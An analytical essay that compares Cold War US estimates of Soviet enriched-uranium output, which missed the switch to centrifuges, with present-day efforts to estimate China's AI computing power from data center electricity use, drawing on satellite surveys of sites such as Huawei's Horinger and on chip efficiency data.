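
Podvig assumes that the Soviet Union made its HEU from uranium that was recovered from plutonium reactor fuel and still contained 0.667 percent uranium-235. With that feed and 0.3 percent tails, a kilogram of 90 percent HEU takes 200 SWU. The plants could therefore have made about 65 tons by mid-1961 and another 125 tons in the next five years, or about 190 tons in total.

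The US figure for mid-1961 is about 16 percent above this calculation, which is too small a difference to establish that the agencies were wrong. If Seversk had four of its six buildings running by August 1957, as the U-2 photographs showed, the calculated total rises by about 4 tons. Using natural uranium as feed would add another 2 or 3 tons, and a modest error in Podvig's figures for early capacity could account for the rest.

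The close agreement is surprising if the agencies assumed American efficiency. Novouralsk and Tomsk together drew about 1,240 megawatts in the late 1950s. At 2,400 kWh per SWU, that load would have produced about 68 tons between mid-1958 and mid-1961. That would leave only 8 tons for all earlier production, for Angarsk and for any growth in the load. The analysts had probably assumed that Soviet machines were less efficient, or that much of the power went elsewhere. They may already have corrected for much of the difference between Soviet and American plants, although without their worksheets this is only an inference.

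The forecast for 1966 was much less accurate, at about 50 percent above the 190 tons that Podvig's capacity figures imply. The agencies expected an average of almost 42 tons a year, while the plants could have made about 25. Even in mid-1966, all four sites together, including their centrifuges, could have made only about 35 tons a year.

The forecast was too high because the agencies overestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would expand its diffusion plants. Missing the centrifuges can't explain the error, since that would have made the forecast too low. By Podvig's dates, centrifuges had contributed about 1 million SWU by mid-1966, enough for 5 tons of weapon-grade uranium. Starting the first full-scale plant two years earlier, as Bukharin's dates imply, would add 7 tons.

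The forecast mattered for military planning. According to CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies, 1961-1966* (1961), the agencies believed in August 1961 that the Soviet Union had enough nuclear weapons for massive attacks by its long-range forces, but that a limited stock of nuclear material restricted the number of weapons for its other air, ground and naval forces. They expected the stock to grow rapidly and ease this limit. If production grew more slowly than they forecast, the limit probably lasted longer.

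Bukharin's 1996 reconstruction would reverse this conclusion. He estimates that the diffusion plants had made 270 tons of HEU by 1962. That implies about 210 to 250 tons by mid-1961, depending on the months in which his growth period starts and ends, which is about three times the US figure. His total for mid-1966 would be more than 400 tons, so even the forecast of 285 tons would have been too low.

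His figures for those years are hard to reconcile with the electricity supply. He assumes straight-line growth to 8.3 million SWU a year in 1962, which implies about 6.6 million in mid-1959. Even at American efficiency, that would have taken 1,800 megawatts. Novouralsk and Tomsk drew about 1,240, so Angarsk would have had to draw the remaining 560 less than two years after it opened.

Bukharin's figure is reasonable for the peak of diffusion but is most likely dated about eight years too early. Bukharin reports that capacity grew by a factor of 2.4 in the change to centrifuges and reached 20 million SWU a year, which implies 8.3 million before the change. Podvig's figures for diffusion capacity reach 7.15 million, but only around 1970. Podvig's figures are a better basis for judging the 1961 estimate, and they suggest that it was about right for the existing stock and much too high for the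 future.

### How much HEU the Soviet Union made

Researchers outside the government had too little information even to try the calculation for the Soviet Union. The United States had published the annual separative work and tails assays of its own plants, so von Hippel and colleagues could estimate American production. For the Soviet Union, they could set a rough upper limit on plutonium but could not make a similar estimate for HEU.

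A few years later, Albright, Walker and Berkhout estimated in *World Inventory of Plutonium and Highly Enriched Uranium, 1992* that the world had about 1,300 tons of HEU. Von Hippel and colleagues had calculated that the United States did enough enrichment before mid-1964 to produce about 745 tons of weapon-grade uranium, before subtracting what went to reactor fuel and tests. If the American stock was near that figure, the Soviet Union and all other countries together had at most about 550 tons.

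In September 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, the Russian atomic energy minister, said that the stock was more than twice as large as commonly believed. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought*, citing a New York Times report, gives the new figure as more than 1,200 tons. The common estimate must therefore have been around 600 tons or less, close to what the world total had implied. A year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times, the US government had agreed to buy 500 tons, "apparently thinking it was most of Moscow's supply."

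Researchers soon raised their figures. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated the world stock at 1,700 tons at the end of 1993, with 60 percent of it in the former Soviet Union. That is about 1,000 tons, excluding material set aside for naval reactors.

Podvig estimates that the Soviet Union produced 1,250 tons of 90 percent HEU, plus or minus 120 tons. He starts with the 400 million SWU that the plants performed through 1987 and subtracts other uses:

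- 67 million SWU for power reactors in the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and Finland
- 40 million for customers in Western Europe
- 28.5 million for naval reactors
- 0.5 million for research reactors

This leaves 264 million. At his average tails assay of 0.265 percent, a kilogram takes 211 SWU, which gives 1,250 tons.

Podvig's figures suggest that production reactors, research reactors, nuclear tests and losses had removed about 60 tons of this HEU by 1993, leaving roughly 1,190 tons, which is close to Mikhailov's figure. Mikhailov also said that 500 tons was "somewhere around 40 percent" of the reserves. This is a looser check, since 35 to 45 percent would mean a stock of about 1,100 to 1,430 tons.

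Uranium supply provides another check on Podvig's total. Making 1,250 tons of HEU at his tails assay takes about 280,000 tons of recovered uranium. He estimates that Soviet reactors had made about 115 tons of plutonium by the end of 1988, at 420 grams per ton of uranium, which would have required roughly the same amount of fuel. This agreement supports his total without relying on the plants' capacities. The evidence would be weaker if the Soviet Union had also made much of its HEU directly from natural uranium.

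Bukharin's total of 1,430 tons is higher than Podvig's because he starts with about 16 million SWU more, enough for about 75 tons, and assigns about 11 million SWU less to reactor fuel, which adds about 50 tons. He also assumes that the plants left more uranium-235 in the tails, so the same separative work produces about 95 tons more. He then deducts about 40 tons for processing losses.

The totals also cover different material. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) excludes naval and production-reactor fuel from its Russian inventory and says that including it would add about 100 to 200 tons, mostly below weapon grade. Differences in coverage could therefore explain a gap of that size between two published totals, but not the whole gap between 600 and 1,200 tons.

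### How much of the shortfall came from the centrifuges

The missed centrifuges added little to the stock of enriched uranium in the 1960s. They had done about 8 million of 65 million SWU by September 1969, the date of the document described by NonPro Archive, according to the calculation based on Podvig's capacities, extended to that month. An analyst who left them out would have missed about 40 tons of weapon-grade uranium, an eighth of the possible total. The amount may be smaller if Bukharin's later dates for the fifth generation are right.

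The undercount grew quickly after that. Of Podvig's 400 million SWU through 1987, centrifuges did about 280 million and diffusion 120 million. At 100 kWh per SWU, the centrifuges used only enough electricity for another 12 million SWU of diffusion. An analyst who knew the true efficiency of the diffusion plants but nothing about centrifuges would therefore have estimated a total of about 132 million SWU.

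Such a low total should have raised suspicion. Reactor fuel and exports required 136 million SWU, so an analyst would have had to conclude that the Soviet Union had made no HEU for weapons. Even if the centrifuges used 300 kWh per SWU, the estimate would have allowed for only about 90 tons of HEU, far too little for a country with tens of thousands of warheads. By the 1980s, analysts could have found the mistake by comparing the estimate with the fuel needs of known reactors, without any evidence from inside the enrichment plants.

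The missed change to centrifuges does not by itself explain the 1993 shortfall. The 120 million SWU from diffusion could have produced about 600 tons of weapons material, roughly the common estimate and half the figure Mikhailov gave, but only if none of it had gone to reactors or exports. With Podvig's figures for those uses, 600 tons of HEU would have required about 263 million SWU in all, more than twice what diffusion provided. Anyone who believed the 600-ton estimate had ignored the reactors, greatly overestimated diffusion, allowed for some centrifuges or used another method.

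The common estimate of Soviet HEU may have come from counting warheads, though no source shows that it did. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Soviet arsenal had peaked at 45,000 warheads, 12,000 more than most people had believed. Bukharin assumes an average of 15 kg of HEU per warhead. At that rate, the expected 33,000 warheads would have contained about 500 tons, which is close to the common estimate, and the actual 45,000 about 675 tons. A count would have missed both the additional warheads and a large reserve of HEU outside them, regardless of how the uranium had been enriched.

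The timing is also evidence against blaming the error on the centrifuges alone. The nuclear trade press had reported in April 1991 that all four Soviet plants used them, more than two years before Mikhailov's statement. Outsiders could not tell from the type of machine how many machines there were or how much of their work went into weapons material.

The size of the error in the official US estimates of the 1970s and 1980s remains unknown. The government has declassified its estimates of the Soviet nuclear program only in part, with many deletions, and agencies may have corrected their figures for centrifuges without saying so publicly. The calculations show that a method based only on electricity could have missed two-thirds of all Soviet enrichment by 1987, but they don't establish whether US intelligence still relied on that method.

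## How well can electricity use show how much AI computing power China has?

Outsiders can estimate a data center's computing power by applying an efficiency figure to its electricity use, much as US analysts estimated an enrichment plant's separative work. As of late 2026, they can usually estimate a large site's electrical power to within a factor of about 1.4. Efficiency is harder to establish, because the best chips a Chinese data center might hold perform more than four times as many operations per watt as the worst. Published figures for China's total computing power are based mostly on chip counts, not electrical power.

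### From site power to work done

A data center's site power is all the power it draws from the grid. Cooling, lighting and losses in power supplies take part of it, and the rest, called IT power, goes to the computing equipment. Site power divided by IT power is the power usage effectiveness (PUE). In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, assumes a PUE at peak load of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators. At 1.4, a site that draws 140 megawatts has 100 megawatts for computing. Annual averages tend to be slightly lower than peak values because cooling takes more power on hot days. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, while the Uptime Institute reports an average of 1.44 for data centers of 30 megawatts or more.

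Only part of the IT power reaches the AI chips themselves. Their servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment, and other machines in the building support the servers. From the specifications of one Nvidia system, Epoch AI derives a combined factor of 1.74, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts accounts for 1,740 watts of IT power. The calculation is then

IT power = site power / PUE

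number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × 1.74)

peak computing power = number of chips × operations per second per chip

work done = peak computing power × utilization × time

Dividing peak computing power by IT power gives the efficiency of the installed system, in operations per second per watt. An analyst who used the efficiency of the bare chip instead would overestimate the site's computing power by 74 percent.

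Peak computing power also depends on the number format. A chip can perform more operations per second when it stores each number in fewer bits, though the calculations are less precise. BF16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses eight and FP4 uses four. Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs use FP8. Operators can often use fewer bits for inference (running a finished model to answer users).

Epoch AI compares different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak 8-bit performance by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022 and is rated at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Manufacturers often advertise twice the usable speed by assuming that the chip can skip many zeros in the data, so Epoch AI halves those ratings.

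Utilization is the share of their peak performance that the chips actually achieve. Chips lose time when they wait for data from memory or from one another, and some stand idle for lack of work. For illustration, if two sites had the same peak, one running at 40 percent utilization would do 60 percent more work than one running at 25 percent. In a study of the chip plans of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to achieve less of their peak than Nvidia's because Huawei's software is less mature, but it does not give a percentage. Epoch AI also reports that changing the inference software can alter performance on identical hardware by more than a factor of ten.

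Electricity use gives little information about chip utilization, since a chip waiting for data still draws power. Most outside estimates therefore cover only peak computing power.

### Estimating power from outside

AI data centers produce so much heat that their cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of equipment, count the units and measure the fans. They estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, so the analysts divide its total capacity by a small overhead factor to get IT power.

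At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 megawatts by standard industry conversions.

Most checks of Epoch AI's model are less close than that. According to the product specifications, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's value, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's value was between 77 and 118 percent of it. But the analysts had tuned the model partly on these same cases, so it may do worse at a new site. They estimate that their figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time.

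Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. The analysts once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They noticed that the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, so the model does not cover them.

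Other evidence can narrow the range. In the United States, backup diesel generators need air quality permits, and the permit files often list each generator's capacity. Substations show how much power a site can take. MISO, an American grid operator, has reported new loads on its network, many of them large data centers. Builders also sometimes publish capacities. For the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI found six sources that put site power between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

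Outside researchers can check only some of this work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch AI publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to analyze the images. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, also uses satellite images but sells its model to companies instead of publishing it.

### How well the method covers China

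The three largest sites in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* are in the United States. As of November, the New Carlisle site of Amazon and the AI company Anthropic had about 1,037 megawatts of IT power capacity, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had 946, and Stargate Abilene had 824. A site may draw less power than its capacity.

American sites dominate the ranking partly because Epoch AI has focused on the United States. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. The database mainly includes sites that will reach at least about 100 megawatts, although Epoch AI accepts smaller ones abroad. China could have a lot of computing power spread across many smaller data centers that are not in the database.

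Chinese sites also offer less evidence. Substations in China often stand inside rectangular buildings, which hide the equipment that analysts would examine at an American site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists regulatory filings among its sources, while Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, on a Chinese site, relies on satellite images, company disclosures and information about chips. Public records still helped the analysts estimate when one building at the Chinese site would start operating, because a local government announced that the building had completed its acceptance filing around September 23, 2026.

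Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows what the method can achieve in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings there. The northern zone had far fewer cooling towers than the others, so they concluded that it probably did not hold powerful AI chips. Four finished buildings in the other two zones had enough cooling equipment for 286 megawatts of IT power. Moving fans and what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower indicated that some of the buildings were running. By November, three of the four were running.

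The site's current IT power is about 170 megawatts, much lower than 286. The fourth building accounts for part of the difference. Epoch AI also assumes that only about 76 percent of the racks are occupied, the reported rate for the surrounding development zone. An analyst who counted cooling units and assumed the halls were full would overestimate the computing power by almost a third.

Two other kinds of equipment support the power estimate. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI compared its figure with the capacities of the substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts). Both are within about 20 percent of the cooling estimate, but all three figures reflect the site's capacity, not its actual use.

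Cottier and Bye couldn't tell from this equipment which chips were inside, so they inferred the chips from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and installation. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, and 8,000 of the earlier 910B. Together these provide about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

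That interval is roughly a factor of two in either direction. Epoch AI's usual error in power is a factor of 1.4 at 80 percent confidence, which corresponds to about 1.5 at 90 percent if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the sources of error are also independent, uncertainty about the chips, the occupancy and everything else would contribute a factor of about 1.7. At Horinger, uncertainty about what the buildings contain therefore matters at least as much as uncertainty about their power, even though the analysts are confident that the chips are Huawei's.

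Cottier and Bye searched broadly across the main Chinese data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Colossus 2 has about 5.6 times as much IT power as Horinger but 14 times as much computing power, so its chips must be about 2.5 times as efficient as Horinger's.

### The efficiency of Huawei's systems

A similar ratio appears in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), which compares two complete systems, Huawei's CloudMatrix, with 384 Ascend 910C chips, and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, with 72 Blackwell chips. Each Huawei chip had about a third of the performance of an Nvidia chip, but Huawei connected more than five times as many. The CloudMatrix reached 300 petaflops (300 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) in BF16, almost double the Nvidia system's rate. It used 4.1 times the power, or 2.5 times the power per operation.

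*Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, from Tom's Hardware, gives a ratio of 2.3, based on 559 kilowatts for the CloudMatrix and 145 for the NVL72. The article lists Huawei's performance as 166 percent higher, but its other figures fit only an advantage of about 66 percent, which puts the NVL72 at about 180 petaflops. Both comparisons use about the same performance, so the difference between 2.3 and 2.5 comes from the power figures.

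Huawei's newest chip in late 2026 is the Ascend 950, which comes in two versions. The 950PR has slower memory and handles the first stage of inference, when a model processes the user's text. The 950DT has faster memory for generating the answer. Huawei rates a cabinet with 64 of the 950DT chips at 58.8 petaflops in FP8 and 114.1 in FP4, with a 100-kilowatt power supply. It rates a server with eight of these chips at 6.43 petaflops in FP8 and 3.40 in BF16. If the cabinet has the same ratio of BF16 to FP8 performance, it reaches about 31 petaflops in BF16.

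The table compares the three systems in the formats they share. The 8-bit figures for the CloudMatrix and the NVL72 use Epoch AI's values of 0.76 H100-equivalents for a 910C and 2.5 for Nvidia's B200, the chip in the NVL72.

| System | BF16, trillion operations per second per watt | 8-bit, trillion operations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 (Ascend 910C) | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Atlas 950 cabinet (Ascend 950DT) | 0.31 | 0.59 |
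| GB200 NVL72 (Nvidia Blackwell) | 1.24 | 2.46 |

On these ratings, Huawei's newer chip, the 950DT, is only a little more than half as efficient as the older 910C. The comparison may understate the 950DT's efficiency, because its cabinet may draw less than the 100 kilowatts it can be supplied with. But the cabinet would have to run on about 57 kilowatts to match the 910C. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger also assumes that efficiency will fall. A sixth building, due in early 2028 with 950DT chips, would add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, or about 270 per megawatt compared with 480 in the existing buildings.

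Huawei had other reasons to choose this design. Many 910C chips contain silicon made by Taiwan's TSMC, but the 950 depends much more on China's SMIC. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the main dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) smaller so that fewer of them would have defects. The 950 also adds support for four-bit numbers (FP4). The 950DT cabinet performs 1.14 trillion FP4 operations per second per watt, slightly more than the CloudMatrix achieves with eight-bit numbers. The two generations are therefore about equally efficient on paper for inference that can use FP4.

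The 950PR may do better. Tom's Hardware reports 1.56 petaflops in FP4 for a 600-watt card with this chip, and TrendForce gives the same power rating. Using Epoch AI's allowance for the power drawn by the rest of the server and other equipment, that is about 1.5 trillion operations per second per watt. Huawei also claims 2.8 times the performance of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. But Nvidia introduced FP4 with Blackwell, the generation after the H20, so this claim probably compares different number formats and doesn't show how efficient the 950PR is.

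Figures for the next systems are even harder to use. TechRadar reports 28.8 exaflops (28,800 petaflops) in FP4 for 576 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, compared with 16 exaflops for Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which connects up to 8,192 chips. Peddie, in *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn’t so super*, notes that Huawei needs 160 cabinets for those 16 exaflops, while Nvidia gets 18 exaflops from five cabinets. By both comparisons Huawei needs far more hardware, but an analyst working from electricity use also needs to know how much power each system draws. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance of Blackwell per megawatt, but this may not apply to 8-bit work.

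Huawei plans to release its Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026). Lockwood lists a system of 4,096 Ascend 960 chips at 8 exaflops in FP8, about twice the 950's performance per chip. If each chip also uses twice the power, the 960 will be no more efficient than the 950.

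The comparison can change when the chips run actual workloads. Tom's Hardware reported a claim that the CloudMatrix outperformed Nvidia processors at running R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But according to Epoch AI's study, when Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a later model on Ascend chips, they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

### Other chips in Chinese data centers

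Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are all increasing production of their own AI chips. JD Cloud and the chip designer Moore Threads plan a cluster of 100,000 processors. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to be used for training. Chip designs differ in efficiency, so Huawei's figures may not hold for a site that uses another company's chips.

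Many Chinese data centers also contain Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by Bernstein, an investment research firm, that Nvidia had 66 percent of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2024, a share that could fall to about 8 percent in the coming years. Chips already sold can keep working long after new sales stop. The rules for new legal purchases conflict. Regulators bar Chinese buyers from using the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, outside China, while Beijing has told technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad. Nvidia assumes no revenue from Chinese data centers in its outlook.

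Smugglers have brought in other components. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled memory could equip 80,000 Ascend chips in 2026. Complete Nvidia chips smuggled into China would be hard to find from outside, because they could be in the same kind of building as legal or domestic ones.

### One site, three kinds of chip

A data center that draws 100 megawatts at full load with a PUE of 1.4 has 71.4 megawatts of IT power. The ranges below assume it is filled with one kind of chip. For the 910C and Blackwell, they run from the efficiency implied by Epoch AI's estimates for Horinger and Colossus 2 to the efficiency in the system ratings. For the 950DT, the range depends on whether the cabinet's 100 kilowatts covers all IT equipment or other IT equipment needs another 14 percent.

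| Chips | Trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt of IT power | Peak computing power, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C (older domestic) | 0.94–1.03 | 34,000–37,000 |
| Ascend 950DT (newest domestic) | 0.52–0.59 | 19,000–21,000 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2.4–2.5 | 86,000–89,000 |

Epoch AI's site estimates and the system ratings draw on much of the same information about the chips, so the narrow range within each row doesn't show that the figures are accurate. The difference between rows matters more, because the same 100 megawatts could support anything from 19,000 to 89,000 H100-equivalents, a factor of more than four. Using a PUE of 1.2 instead of 1.4 would raise every figure by only 17 percent.

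Differences in utilization could widen the gap. At illustrative rates of 40 percent for Nvidia chips and 25 percent for Huawei's, the Blackwell site would do about seven times as much work as the 950DT site.

An efficiency figure also goes out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing power has doubled every seven. These trends imply that computing power per watt at the largest sites rises by about 40 percent a year. At Google's Omaha site, Epoch AI expects power to grow by two-thirds by 2028 and computing power to grow 4.5-fold. At Horinger, it expects power to double but computing power to rise by only about three-quarters.

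Announced power figures can overstate current computing power because a site may take years to fill. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips for inference at a data center in Inner Mongolia. The whole project is meant to reach about a gigawatt. The planned chips would fill 2,500 of Huawei's cabinets and need roughly 285 megawatts of IT power, or 400 megawatts of site power at a PUE of 1.4. They would provide about 75,000 to 80,000 H100-equivalents. An estimate that assumed the full gigawatt was already powering such chips would be nearly 200,000 H100-equivalents.

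### Estimates of the national total

The most detailed recent figures are chip counts. Cottier and Bye cite estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C and 600,000 Ascend 910B chips by the end of March 2026. Each 910C is equivalent to 0.76 H100s, so the 910Cs provide about 690,000 H100-equivalents. Patel and colleagues' production figures imply that a 910B has one main die and a 910C has two, so a 910B should have about half the performance of a 910C. On that assumption, the two types total roughly 920,000 H100-equivalents.

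Huawei has added to this since March. Epoch AI's median estimate for all of 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's worldwide output. If Huawei makes and sells chips at a steady rate all year, its total would reach about 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of December. If nearly all the chips stay in China and remain in use, this is a rough minimum for the country's stock, because it leaves out chips designed by Nvidia and by Chinese companies other than Huawei.

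Any estimate of China's total AI computing power depends strongly on how many chips it imports. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s exported to China in 2026 would provide more AI computing power than the country could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic performance as an H100, so these chips would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

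Estimates based on spending are much less certain. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026. At $20,000 per chip, the price that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT, $12 billion would buy 600,000 chips, only 40 percent of Epoch AI's production estimate. Huawei probably charges much less for its other chips, and some chips made in 2026 may not be sold until 2027. Without a list of prices and models, the revenue figure is not enough to determine the number of chips.

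Official statements use units that are hard to compare. Hanso (2025) reports a government target of 300 exaflops of national computing capacity for 2025, measured in FP32, a 32-bit format. Chips perform far fewer operations per second in FP32 than in 8-bit formats, so the target implies much more hardware than the same number of 8-bit operations would. Someone who misread it as 8-bit would calculate only about 150,000 H100-equivalents, less than twice Horinger's capacity. The target also covers computing in general, and it is a goal rather than a measurement of AI chips in use.

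Huawei says that more than 1,000 Ascend supernodes, its term for systems that work as one large computer, are in use. If each were a CloudMatrix 384, they would contain 384,000 chips and provide about 290,000 H100-equivalents, using about 560 megawatts. But Huawei also uses the term for systems of several thousand chips, so the total can't be reliably estimated from the number of supernodes alone.

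To estimate China's AI computing power from electricity use, analysts would have to find most of the sites. The 907,000 Ascend 910Cs alone would need about 1,300 megawatts of IT power, nearly eight times what Horinger has, and Cottier and Bye found no more than a few sites of Horinger's size. Epoch AI lists 96 data centers worldwide with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, but most are American. Subtracting ordinary uses from China's total electricity consumption would not help much, because the result would still include data centers with few or no AI chips, such as the northern zone at Horinger.

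Even a complete survey of Chinese data centers would measure only the computing power inside the country. Chinese companies can also run Nvidia chips abroad, and Beijing's instructions encourage them to do so. An estimate of how much computing power those companies can use therefore also needs evidence from other countries.

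## Does the centrifuge error carry over to estimates of Chinese computing power?

The error carries over in part. Analysts cannot tell from electricity use how efficient Chinese data centers are, just as they could not tell how efficient Soviet enrichment plants were. But the chips likely to be in those data centers differ in efficiency by a factor of about four, far less than diffusion machines and centrifuges did. Outsiders also have other ways to find out which chips China has.

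Several authors have compared AI chips with uranium enrichment. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024), a chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data center to an enrichment plant. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) repeats the comparison and adds that outsiders can detect both a data center and the power station that feeds it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likens the chips to the enriched uranium itself and proposes controlling them the same way. An earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), draws lessons from arms control. These works are mainly about controlling a technology. The comparison with the American measurement error of 1964 seems to be new.

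### New chips in known halls

Estimating a data center's computing power from its electricity use requires an assumption about the chips inside. An analyst today might assume that American export controls keep China on inefficient chips. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the latest Chinese chips "require substantially more power to operate" than American ones. *Can China achieve AI supremacy?*, a summary of research by Bernstein, puts Chinese chips at roughly 25 percent of American efficiency. Both statements are reasonable descriptions of chips made in China, but it would be a mistake to apply them to every data center in China.

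The table shows how much computing power one megawatt of IT power supports with different chips. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under license. Its value is based on the estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and on the assumption that an H200 system draws as much power as an H100 system.

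| Chips | H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power | Compared with the 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 280 | 1 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 480 | 1.7 |
| Nvidia H200 | 770 | 2.8 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 1,200 | 4.3 |

If an analyst assumed that a building full of Blackwell chips held 950DT chips, its true computing power would be 4.3 times the estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents, assuming the chips are Huawei's, but the site's 170 megawatts could support about 204,000 with other chips.

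An operator could replace a data center's chips with more efficient ones without changing anything visible from outside, much as the old diffusion halls at Novouralsk hid centrifuges. Data center operators replace chips far more often than the Soviet Union replaced enrichment machines. An operator with a fixed grid connection also has good reason to use the most efficient chips available, so power draw could stay the same for years while computing power rose.

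Better chips may also reach China illegally. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it imported from Nvidia. If smuggled chips replaced domestic ones in a known Chinese building, an estimate based on power would not reflect the change.

An analyst could also overestimate computing power by assuming that every new chip is more efficient than the last. By Huawei's ratings, the 950DT is less efficient at 8-bit work than the older 910C, so this assumption would make the estimate for a new site full of 950DT chips too high.

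### A smaller gap and more evidence

Diffusion and centrifuges separate isotopes by different physical processes, and the change from one to the other cut Soviet electricity use per SWU by a factor of roughly 20 to 30. Chinese and American AI chips are the same kind of machine and differ in how advanced their manufacturing technology is. An analyst who knew nothing about the chips in a building could assume 580 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the geometric mean of the highest and lowest values in the table, and be wrong by a factor of 2.1 at most. For enrichment, the geometric mean of 2,400 kWh per SWU for diffusion and 100 for centrifuges could be wrong by a factor of 4.9.

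A partial change in technology would also cause a smaller error in estimates of computing power than in estimates of enrichment. Moving a tenth of a diffusion plant's power to early centrifuges could more than double its output, while moving the same share of a 950DT site's power to Blackwell chips would raise its computing power by only a third.

This argument depends on which chips reach China. If efficiency elsewhere kept rising by 40 percent a year, a country that made no progress would take almost nine years to fall twentyfold behind. But Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. If that held for 8-bit work, Rubin would be about 23 times as efficient as the 950DT, as large a gap as between diffusion and centrifuges. The claim probably reflects other workloads, and Rubin chips would have to be smuggled into China under current rules. Still,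 the several-fold gap applies only to the chips in the table, and it could widen.

Outsiders also know much more about chips than they knew about the centrifuges the Soviet Union hid in closed cities. Huawei sells its chips to other companies and publishes their ratings. A buyer can measure how much power a chip draws, time its calculations or take it apart. An analyst can therefore check a chip's efficiency without entering the data center under study, although this does not show which chips it contains.

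Large purchases also leave records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Of these, 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them, 1.12 million are attributed to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. In an interview with ChinaTalk, the historian Chris Miller argued that the final destination of chips is easier to find than that of smuggled cocaine, because the chips go to perhaps a hundred data centers. His host, Jordan Schneider, objected that they may first pass through a hundred distributors and thousands of other places.

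Schneider's objection matters less for a national estimate than for catching smugglers. An analyst who knows how many chips entered China does not need to know the route each one took. In the Soviet case, a reliable count of the centrifuges leaving the factories would have been enough to correct the national estimate, even if nobody knew how many went to each plant.

### Secret chips, number formats and better algorithms

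A military or intelligence program might use chips that nobody sells or describes in public. Huawei's continued sales of less efficient chips are poor evidence against this, just as a large diffusion complex was poor evidence that the Soviet Union had no centrifuges.

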